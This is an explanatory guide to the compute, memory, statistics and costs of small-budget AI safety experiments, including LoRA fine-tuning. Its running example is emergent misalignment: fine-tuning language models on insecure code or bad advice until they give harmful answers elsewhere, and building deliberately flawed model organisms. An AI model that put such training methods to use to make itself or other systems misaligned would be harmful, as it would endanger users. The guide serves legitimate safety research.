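# Doing AI safety research on a limited compute budget

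## Where the compute in a safety experiment goes

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers take a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, train it in a particular way, then ask it questions and measure its answers. These experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The largest AI companies have enormous numbers of GPUs, while academics, independent researchers and small nonprofits usually have a handful. How much these smaller groups can learn depends on which part of an experiment uses the most GPU time.

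In a typical small study, a researcher takes a model with eight billion parameters (8B), trains it further on a few thousand bad examples from one narrow field, and then tests it on unrelated topics. Sometimes the model gives harmful answers there too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran this experiment on models of many sizes, including two 8B models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, had it complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and used a second language model, the judge, to score the 720 results. The same study with a single 8B model is about as small as a serious safety experiment gets, and it already includes most of the steps that use compute in larger ones.

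### How a model is made

A language model is a long list of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in large matrices. It processes and generates text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model uses a long chain of matrix multiplications to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process until the answer is finished.

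When a model trains on existing text, it computes probabilities for each next token. A second pass then runs backward through the same matrices to calculate how each parameter should change to make the real text more likely, and a program called the optimizer makes the changes. Pretraining starts with random parameters and repeats this process over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a much smaller set of text. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a problem instead of imitating a fixed set, a checking program or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

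These stages use vastly different amounts of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour) behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the 7B version on 6 trillion tokens took 234,475 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning it to follow instructions, on about 1.7 billion tokens, took 167. Almost everything a small group does depends on somebody else having paid for the pretraining and released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and change.

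### What a GPU offers

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes three properties that limit what a GPU can do: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units (the bandwidth), and how much its memory holds. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, which is one operation on numbers.

NVIDIA lists the H100, a widely used data-center GPU, with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. That speed assumes matrices with zeros in a special pattern, and the speed is half that for ordinary matrices. The RTX 5090, a consumer card, has 32 GB of memory (NVIDIA, *GeForce RTX 5090*), a bandwidth of up to 1.8 terabytes per second (HotHardware, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*), and a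 speed of about 210 trillion FLOPs per second (HMC-Tech, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*).

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | about 210 trillion FLOPs |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 990 trillion FLOPs |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 26.8 TB/s | about 7,900 trillion FLOPs |

No real job reaches the figures in the last column. A job's utilization is the share of that figure it does reach. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) takes 40% as typical for training, but utilization can fall below 1% when generating text.

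### Why generating text strains bandwidth and training strains memory

To produce one token, a GPU has to read every parameter of the model from memory. An 8B model in 16-bit numbers takes up 16 GB, which an H100 reads in nearly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, at two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. If the H100 generates one answer at a time, it therefore produces at most about 210 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

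The remedy is to generate many answers at once, because the GPU can then use each read of the parameters for all of them. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit on an H100 at about 300 tokens per read. A prompt reaches that easily because all its tokens exist beforehand, so the GPU can process them together. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes reading a prompt as limited by arithmetic and writing an answer as limited by memory bandwidth.

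GPU memory limits how many answers can be generated at once. The model stores intermediate results for each token it has processed, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. For Llama 3 8B, the dimensions given in *roofline analysis for prefill and decoding* (2025) imply a cache of about 131 kilobytes per token. Three hundred conversations of 500 tokens then need about 20 GB, which fits easily on an H100 alongside the model. If a model reasons at length before it answers and each text runs to 10,000 tokens, fewer than fifty fit. The GPU must also read each answer's own cache at every step, and batching doesn't let answers share those reads.

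Newer chips have not removed the imbalance between bandwidth and arithmetic speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100*, the B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 2.3 times its speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Training, by contrast, keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, because all the text is available from the start and the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights from memory. Its main limit is memory capacity. *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) counts, at full 32-bit precision, 4 bytes for each parameter, 4 for its gradient (the change that the backward pass computed) and 8 for two running averages that the usual optimizer keeps. For eight billion parameters, that comes to 128 GB. Training also has to store the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text, because the backward pass needs them again. So a card that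 can run an 8B model with 64 GB to spare cannot fine-tune the whole model this way.

### Five kinds of experiment

Most empirical safety work consists of five kinds of experiment, alone or in combination, and they press on different parts of the hardware.

The most common job is scoring a model on a test set. If the model writes its own answers, memory bandwidth limits the speed. If the researcher supplies the answers and only measures how probable the model finds them, the GPU doesn't have to generate text, and the job takes far less GPU time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used both methods on three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Sampling eight answers to each of 168 prompts, or 1,344 per model, gave misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The second method compared the probabilities of prewritten bad and good answers in 60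 pairs. Fine-tuning had shifted the medical and financial models toward the bad answer in 59 pairs each, and the sports model in 58. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the models, but it doesn't show how often they would produce bad answers when writing their own, and most of the pairs came from a selection of the medical model's outputs.

Reading activations, for example to look for signs of deception inside a model, also needs only the reading pass, so there are no gradients to store. The difficulty is storing the activations. One vector of 4,096 numbers for each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers takes up 262 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens fill about 260 GB of disk. Researchers who know which layer they need can store that one alone, which takes about 8 GB.

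Fine-tuning a model organism, a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, is limited mainly by memory and takes little time. If the 5,400 examples in the 8B study average 500 tokens, they total 2.7 million tokens, which an H100 would process in about 15 minutes at the speed of Olmo 3's instruction fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning takes much more compute because it puts sampling inside the training loop. Each update changes the model, so it has to generate new answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured sampling at 49% of the time per step with fairly short answers, and cites measurements of over 90% with long ones. Sampling also takes much of the time on small hardware. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), a 1.5B model on four GPUs spent at least half of its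 training time sampling. Some of that sampling is wasted, because a common method scores each answer relative to the others for the same question, and the model learns nothing when all the scores are the same. Memory is tight as well, because it has to hold the parameters, gradients, optimizer averages and KV cache, as *NgramRL* (2026) points out. For the 7B instruction model in the Olmo 3 family, Morrison and colleagues report 3,305 GPU-hours of sampling and 472 of updates, together more than twenty times the compute used for its instruction fine-tuning.

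Pretraining on altered data, such as data with every document about a dangerous subject removed, mainly requires a lot of arithmetic. Repeating Olmo 3's 7B pretraining on eight H100s would take more than three years. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates that training a 4B model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000, which corresponds to three months on eight A100s, the generation before the H100. Small groups that pretrain at all therefore use much smaller models or much less text.

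### What a small budget looks like

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, usually cards with 24, 48 or 80 GB. Few rented cloud GPUs, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that 85% of academics in a 2024 survey had no budget for cloud compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that, among language-processing papers that report their hardware, the A100 was the most common GPU in 2025 and using more than 32 GPUs remained rare.

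Safety researchers on fellowships often have a budget for compute instead of their own machines. According to *mats 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant's account of the MATS training program, MATS budgeted $1,000 of compute per fellow per week and planned to double that for the next cohort. A few fellows who worked on reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 on compute in three months.

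A small budget means hardware ranging from a consumer card to a rented eight-GPU machine, or node. A 32 GB card can run an 8B model at 16-bit precision, read its activations and sample from it in moderate batches. One 80 GB GPU can sample in large batches and has room for fine-tuning methods that leave most parameters frozen. A node of eight such GPUs has enough memory for full fine-tuning of an 8B model. Three days on a node make 576 GPU-hours, enough to run Olmo 3 7B's instruction fine-tuning three times or about 1/400 of its pretraining.

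### Four quantities to cut

A researcher can reduce the compute that any experiment uses by choosing a smaller model, training on fewer tokens, sampling fewer tokens, or doing fewer repeat runs. Each of these changes can also affect the result, and research on emergent misalignment has examples of all four.

Model size affects the compute used throughout an experiment, because the arithmetic and bandwidth needed for each token grow in proportion to it. But small models can miss an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had a consistent effect only in models above 200B parameters, and they could detect none in the 8B models. Someone who had tried only an 8B model might have concluded that the effect did not exist. Training on reckless medical advice produced it in all 12 models they trained, so the choice of dataset can partly make up for a model's small size.

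Training on fewer tokens carries a similar risk. In one 43-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671B model, had learned 93% of the narrow task by step 8 but showed no significant misalignment at that point. It was badly misaligned by the end, so stopping at step 8 to save money would have produced a null result.

Sampling answers can take more GPU time than training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a run) for each. Testing eight saved stages of each of those four runs produces about 23,000 answers per model. At 200 tokens each, an H100 generating them one at a time would need six hours, compared with roughly one hour for all the training. Asking fewer questions saves compute but makes the results less precise, since halving the statistical error takes four times as many independent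 answers. A short list of questions can also mislead. The original study of the effect, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked afterward for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Repeated runs are the easiest thing to cut, and perhaps the most dangerous. Three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed a significant effect with one random seed but not with the other. Runs that don't appear in the final paper also cost money. Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings took 82% of the compute behind Olmo 3, and 93% of the compute in its fine-tuning stage, so a budget that covers only the final run of the 8B study leaves out most of the compute the study is likely to use.

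## Estimating compute, memory and money before a run

A researcher can work out most of an experiment's cost on paper from the size of the model and the amount of text it will process. Suppose the plan is to fine-tune an 8B model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. With four conditions (three kinds of bad advice and a harmless control) and five seeds for each, that makes twenty runs.

### Operations and time

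When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, therefore takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. The backward pass takes twice as many, because the GPU computes two gradients at every matrix, and each takes a multiplication as large as the forward one. The first gradient is for the weights. The second is for the matrix's inputs and is used to compute the gradients in the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

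One run in the example processes 3 million tokens, so it takes 6 × 8 billion × 3 million operations, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The run time is the number of operations divided by the GPU's effective speed, which is its peak speed times its utilization. An H100 with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 40% needs about six minutes per run, or about two hours for all twenty runs.

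Small fine-tuning jobs often fall well short of 40% utilization. The Olmo 3 figures from Morrison and colleagues work out to about 30% of an H100's peak for pretraining and only 12% for instruction fine-tuning. At 12%, each run in the example takes twenty minutes instead of six.

Researchers can measure their utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × parameters and dividing by the GPU's peak speed. An 8B model training at 3,000 tokens per second on an H100 has a utilization of about 15%. NVIDIA's monitoring tool displays a different percentage, the share of time in which the GPU was doing any work. That figure can reach 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle.

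### Memory

Full fine-tuning usually does its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because most updates are so small that a 16-bit weight would round them away. Each parameter then needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 4 for the master copy. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages that take another 8. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, the same as training entirely in 32-bit numbers, so working in 16 bits makes training faster but doesn't reduce the memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer state.

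Training the 8B model takes 128 GB of memory, so it doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100, even though the arithmetic takes only minutes. Two H100s can hold it if each stores half of the weights, gradients and optimizer averages, which leaves 16 GB on each for everything else. Low-rank adapters avoid most of the problem, because only the few numbers being trained need gradients and optimizer averages.

The remaining memory has to hold the activations. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B stores roughly 5 MB of activations per token for the backward pass, so a batch of eight examples, or 4,000 tokens, takes about 20 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduces this by storing only the input to each of the 32 layers, about 1 GB for the batch, and recomputing the rest of a layer's activations when the backward pass reaches it. This adds the equivalent of one forward pass, so training takes 8 operations per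 parameter per token instead of 6, and the six-minute run takes eight minutes.

Another way to save memory is to process the batch a few examples at a time and add up the gradients before the update. This needs no extra arithmetic, but very small groups lower hardware utilization.

Some runs that are estimated to fit in memory still run out at the model's last step, where it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. At 4 bytes per score, that is half a megabyte for each token of text, or 2 GB for a batch of about 4,000 tokens, and the gradients of the scores can take up another 2 GB.

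### Where the formulas fail

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the number of operations depends on these active parameters, while memory depends on all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it takes less than five times as much arithmetic per token as training an 8B model, but at 16 bytes per parameter it needs almost 11 terabytes of memory, the capacity of more than 130 H100s.

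The operation count is too low for long texts because it leaves out attention, the step in which each token uses information from the tokens before it. For Llama 3 8B, attention adds less than 1% to the count at 500 tokens and about 16% at 10,000, and it doubles the total at around 60,000.

A compute estimate based on average example length can be too low, because a simple training script pads every example in a batch to the length of the longest. If the average is 500 tokens and the longest in a typical batch is 2,000, the GPU does four times the expected work, most of it on padding. Packing several short examples into one sequence avoids this waste, provided the software stops them from attending to one another.

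### How many answers to sample

The cost of testing depends on how many answers the study needs, and that depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Suppose the control model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the model trained on bad advice 3%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is about

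n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket measures how much yes-or-no results scatter around their true rates. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 765 answers per group. The researcher would expect about 8 harmful answers in one group and 23 in the other.

Large effects take far fewer answers to detect. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 80 per group, while telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. The formula also somewhat underestimates the number needed when harmful answers are this rare, and a more cautious test needs about 860 per group for the original comparison, rather than 765. If three conditions are compared with one control, each comparison could produce a false result by chance. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the original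 765 to about 1,020.

If none of a model's 300 answers are harmful, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that its rate of harmful answers is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 answers, none of them harmful.

### Why more answers cannot replace more seeds

These calculations assume that every answer is independent, but the same training run affects every answer from a given model. Sampling one model 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of its rate, but little information about the rate the same training would produce with another seed. Some results in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments did change with the seed.

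A condition's average rate has two sources of error:

error² = (spread between seeds)² ÷ number of seeds + p(1 − p) ÷ total answers

Sampling more answers shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average rate is 3% and individual runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Five seeds with 153 answers each (765 in total) give a standard error of 1.09 points. Sampling ten times as many answers from the same five seeds reduces it to 0.92, while spreading the original 765 answers over ten seeds reduces it to 0.88 with a tenth of the sampling.

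With only a few seeds, the test also has to estimate the spread from the runs. A standard comparison of five runs against five has 80% power only when the gap between conditions is about twice the spread of the measured rates. In the example that is nearly 5 points, so the study would probably miss the difference between a rate of 1% and a rate of 3%. If rates in both conditions have a spread of 2 points across seeds, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 17 seeds per condition, even with unlimited answers from each run.

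### What a GPU-hour costs

There are three main ways to rent a GPU. A contract fixes the price for months or years, and the customer often pays a quarter in advance. On-demand rental is billed by the hour at a posted price, and the customer can stop at any time. Spot rental is usually cheaper, but its price changes with demand and the provider can take the machine back at short notice.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and buyers. By April, the middle half of one-year prices was between $2.10 and $2.70, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 in January and were sold out from February through April. The composite index,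 which blends several kinds of rental, hardly changed during the shortage, from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March.

Advertised GPU prices can exceed what renters actually pay. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). On November 28, the H100 was at $2.95 and the newer B200 at $9.52 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The B200 thus costs 3.2 times as much for about 2.3 times the arithmetic, so the H100 is the better buy for a job that fits on it. Prices may not keep rising, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

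A small group should usually plan with the on-demand price. Renting one H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 per hour costs about $20,600, which is less than paying $3.53 per hour on demand only if the group uses the GPU for more than two thirds of the year. Spot machines suit short fine-tuning runs because an interruption loses only minutes of work, but they aren't reliably cheap. During the shortage in early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200 spot machines on Amazon's cloud.

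### The whole bill

The budget below assumes $3.53 per GPU-hour and 800 answers from each of the twenty trained models, which is enough to compare individual runs. Each training run uses two H100s for twenty minutes, about half of it spent loading the model and saving the result. The answers average 200 tokens. One H100 generates 5,000 tokens per second by working on many answers at once, but starting the software adds five minutes per model. The judge reads about 1,000 tokens per answer, most of them instructions. The budget assumes the judge costs $5 per million tokens, roughly the average that SemiAnalysis reported for its own use of AI tools in early 2026.

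| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training 20 models | 13.3 GPU-hours | $47 |
| Sampling 16,000 answers | 2 GPU-hours | $7 |
| Judging 16,000 answers | 16 million tokens | $80 |
| Total | | $134 |

The judge accounts for 60% of the bill, and its share grows quickly as it has more to read. Testing eight saved stages of each run, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, would raise the cost of judging to $640 without any more training. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering and the judge reads all of it, judging costs over $860. Showing the judge only the final answers brings that back to $80, but the study then provides no information about the reasoning.

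The choice of judge matters even more. Fronset's *When Claude Opus 5.5 Earns Its Price Over Claude Sonnet 5.5* reports that the two models scored about the same at judging whether a claim stays consistent, but Sonnet cost $0.03 per run of the task and Opus $0.36. If judging one answer cost as much as one such run, the 16,000 judgments would cost $480 with Sonnet and $5,760 with Opus. The similar scores are a good reason to try Sonnet before paying twelve times as much for Opus, though they don't establish that Sonnet can recognize misaligned answers.

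Price quotes for judges also go out of date within weeks. The average price of AI models, weighted by the number of tokens sold, fell 39% between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, so a particular judge's price may have changed much less.

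With these costs, a researcher can decide how to divide the money between seeds and answers. The best number of answers per run is approximately

√[(cost of a run ÷ cost of an answer) × p(1 − p) ÷ (spread between seeds)²]

Here an additional run costs about $2.70 before judging, and an additional answer costs half a cent. With a rate of 3%, the formula gives about 800 answers per run if the seeds differ by only half a percentage point, and about 200 if they differ by 2 points. Cutting the answers per run from 800 to 200 would save $60 across the study, enough for sixteen more runs, which would raise the number of seeds per condition from five to nine.

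### How much the choice of experiments matters

Two researchers with the same GPU can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research problems, including choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each participant, human or AI, had 40 hours of H100 time and could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

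The baseline was the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, at least two per problem. A model that reached the same score with half the compute received a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts needed less than three GPU-hours to match its result from forty. Once o1 had a working solution, it tended to spend the rest of its budget adjusting that solution's settings.

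Some of the human experts' habits seem worth copying. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Humans usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and canceled about five, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24. Another strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed or canceled one except for a bug. Its multiplier was still 1.7 (with an interval that includes 1), so a researcher can apparently do well on these problems without the experts' habits.

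Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run, and the compute it needed fell by a factor of 1.38. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the gain may be due to chance. The total cost rose by 53%.

These multipliers may not apply to safety research. The eight problems had a fast, precise score to maximize, while a safety study often has to establish whether an effect exists. On four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the scoring method was hidden, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

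In the same experiment, an average human attempt cost $9,123, counting salary at $119 an hour, and the GPU accounted for at most $100 of that. An hour of a researcher's time costs about as much as 34 hours on an H100 at $3.53 an hour. A day of that time therefore costs far more than it could save on the $47 training bill, but it can easily pay for itself if it prevents a useless experiment.

### Pilot runs and staged spending

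A pilot run carries out every step of the study at a small scale, from training to the judge's scores, and replaces the assumptions in the budget with measurements. The smallest version trains for about twenty steps on the longest examples in the dataset, which shows whether the job fits in memory and how many tokens it processes per second. The researcher then samples about fifty answers, sends them to the judge and reads them all. Judges sometimes return scores in an unexpected format or mark refusals as harmful, and both problems are easy to fix at this point.

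The next stage should include a condition already known to work. For emergent misalignment, that could be the reckless medical advice that worked in every model Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Three seeds of that condition and three of the harmless control cost about $40 at the prices above. If the known effect doesn't appear, the researcher should find out why before starting the remaining runs.

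Six runs also give a first, very rough estimate of the spread between seeds. With three seeds in a condition, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value, so it is safer to plan the number of seeds for a somewhat larger spread than the pilot found. If the researcher uses the pilot to choose the test questions, the pilot's answers should stay out of the final results, because questions picked for showing an effect exaggerate it.

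Short runs are better for ranking options than for measuring them. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt off after 5 of its 40 GPU-hours, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94), but their estimate of how fast models were improving did. A small group can likewise use short runs to discard bad settings, then use full runs to measure the effect.

The budget also needs to cover work that never reaches the paper. If final runs made up the same share of the total as they did for Olmo 3, the $134 study would cost about $750 in all, or $1,900 going by Olmo 3's fine-tuning stage alone. A group that follows a published recipe has less searching to do, so the lower figure is a reasonable starting point. Releasing the money in stages limits how much a broken setup can waste. The group could release perhaps $20 for the technical test, $100 for the known effect and its repairs,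 and the rest only after both have worked.

The researcher should write down the stopping rules before the main runs begin, because stopping as soon as a result becomes significant produces false positives. If there is no real effect, someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result will still report an effect about 14% of the time. A researcher who tests only halfway through and at the end can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.029 both times.

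Stopping early because no effect has appeared doesn't create false positives, but it can miss real effects. The decision to stop should be based on completed runs, because misalignment can appear after the model has learned the narrow task. In Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek run, ending training once the task loss leveled off would have saved most of the compute but missed the result.

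## Low-rank adapters: fine-tuning a large model by training few numbers

Full fine-tuning of the 8B model in the example takes two H100s. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes only one GPU, because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. LoRA has become the standard way to fine-tune on limited hardware. However, it has settings that full fine-tuning doesn't, and a bad choice can leave the model almost unchanged, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the training data had no effect.

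### How an adapter works

Take one weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is much smaller than m or n, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. W stays frozen, so the optimizer changes only A and B. When a token passes through the layer, A compresses its n numbers to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change to the layer's output. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 32 together hold about 262,000.

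A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. They can't both start at zero, because each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor. Both gradients would then be zero, and neither matrix would ever change.

After training, the researcher can either add the adapter to W or keep it as a separate file. Adding it gives an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed. At rank 32, the separate file is about 0.18 GB, compared with 16 GB for a whole 8B model. Saving eight checkpoints from each of twenty runs therefore takes about 28 GB of disk instead of 2.6 TB. Keeping adapters separate also lets one copy of the model serve many of them at once.

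### Memory and arithmetic

A rank-32 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 88 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model. Only these parameters need gradients, a master copy and optimizer averages, which bring them to 16 bytes each, or 1.4 GB. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or 16 GB. The total is 17.4 GB, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning.

An adapter barely reduces activation memory, because computing the gradient of A requires the same layer inputs as computing the gradient of W. With gradient checkpointing, the activations and vocabulary scores for a batch of 4,000 tokens add about 5 GB. The job then fits on a 32 GB consumer card, and storing the frozen weights in 4 bits reduces memory use further. On an 80 GB H100, the same batch fits without checkpointing. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze reports a similar gain on a 4B model, where one H100 could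 train on four 4,096-token sequences at a time with an adapter but only one with full fine-tuning.

The adapter also removes about a third of the arithmetic. For a square matrix with N rows, the forward pass and the two gradients each take N² multiply-and-add steps per token. A frozen matrix doesn't need the weight gradient. The two adapter matrices have N × r numbers each and need all three calculations, which adds 6Nr steps. Relative to full fine-tuning, the cost is

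(2N² + 6Nr) ÷ 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

With N = 4,096, this comes to 68% at rank 32 and 79% at rank 256. The estimate therefore falls from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4, or from 8 to about 6 with gradient checkpointing.

Low-rank adapters save only a modest amount of money on a small study. If a run still takes twenty minutes but uses one H100 instead of two, training the twenty models costs about $24 instead of $47. The smaller hardware requirement matters more, since many groups have only one suitable GPU.

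### How much an adapter can learn

Most current advice on adapters goes back to *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, and compared them with full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves each parameter per step, and a poor choice can make one method look worse than another, so they tried a range of learning rates for every condition. By contrast, when Lee, Ko and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA variants for *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), they found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate.

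In the supervised experiments, Schulman's team trained for one pass over Tulu 3, a set of instruction-following examples, and part of OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then learned more slowly after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

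The team attributes this to limited capacity. Earlier work on synthetic facts found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. The per-token figure overestimates what an adapter has to store, because a model can learn a general pattern without memorizing the text. Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, *LoRA Primer*, gives a rough rule based on this idea, that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. The example study has at most 3 million such tokens, and a rank-32 adapter has nearly thirty times as many parameters.

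The rule seems cautious. Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using up to 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, but rank 8 kept up while training only about 17 million parameters on 30 million output tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab sells adapter training as a service, so results from other groups are stronger evidence. In the largest independent test, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6B to 32B, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. These loss measurements don't show whether the two methods produce the same safety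 behavior.

O'Neill and colleagues also varied the rank on two of the models. Rank 8 gave a loss 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than rank 64. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives each correct token about 1% less probability. Rank 32 was within 0.003 nats of rank 64, and rank 128 was barely better than rank 64.

### The learning rate

Schulman's team found that the best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to results from 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, which the team cannot fully explain. For runs under about 100 steps, the best factor seemed to be around 15. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and this slow phase takes up a larger share of a short run.

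The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, because the formula divides by the rank r. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each a column of B times a row of A, and the first training step is expected to change every piece by the same amount. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, which stays the same size however many pieces there are.

*Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a single-GPU reproduction by mlsquare, also found that the best learning rate for adapters was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 instruction examples, and the best rates were 0.00025 for a rank-256 adapter and 0.000025 for full fine-tuning, with identical test losses. O'Neill and colleagues found a larger factor, about 33, with 0.001 working best for adapters at every model size. The disagreement matters less than it appears to because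 the loss is fairly flat around the best rate. In their experiments, using 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case.

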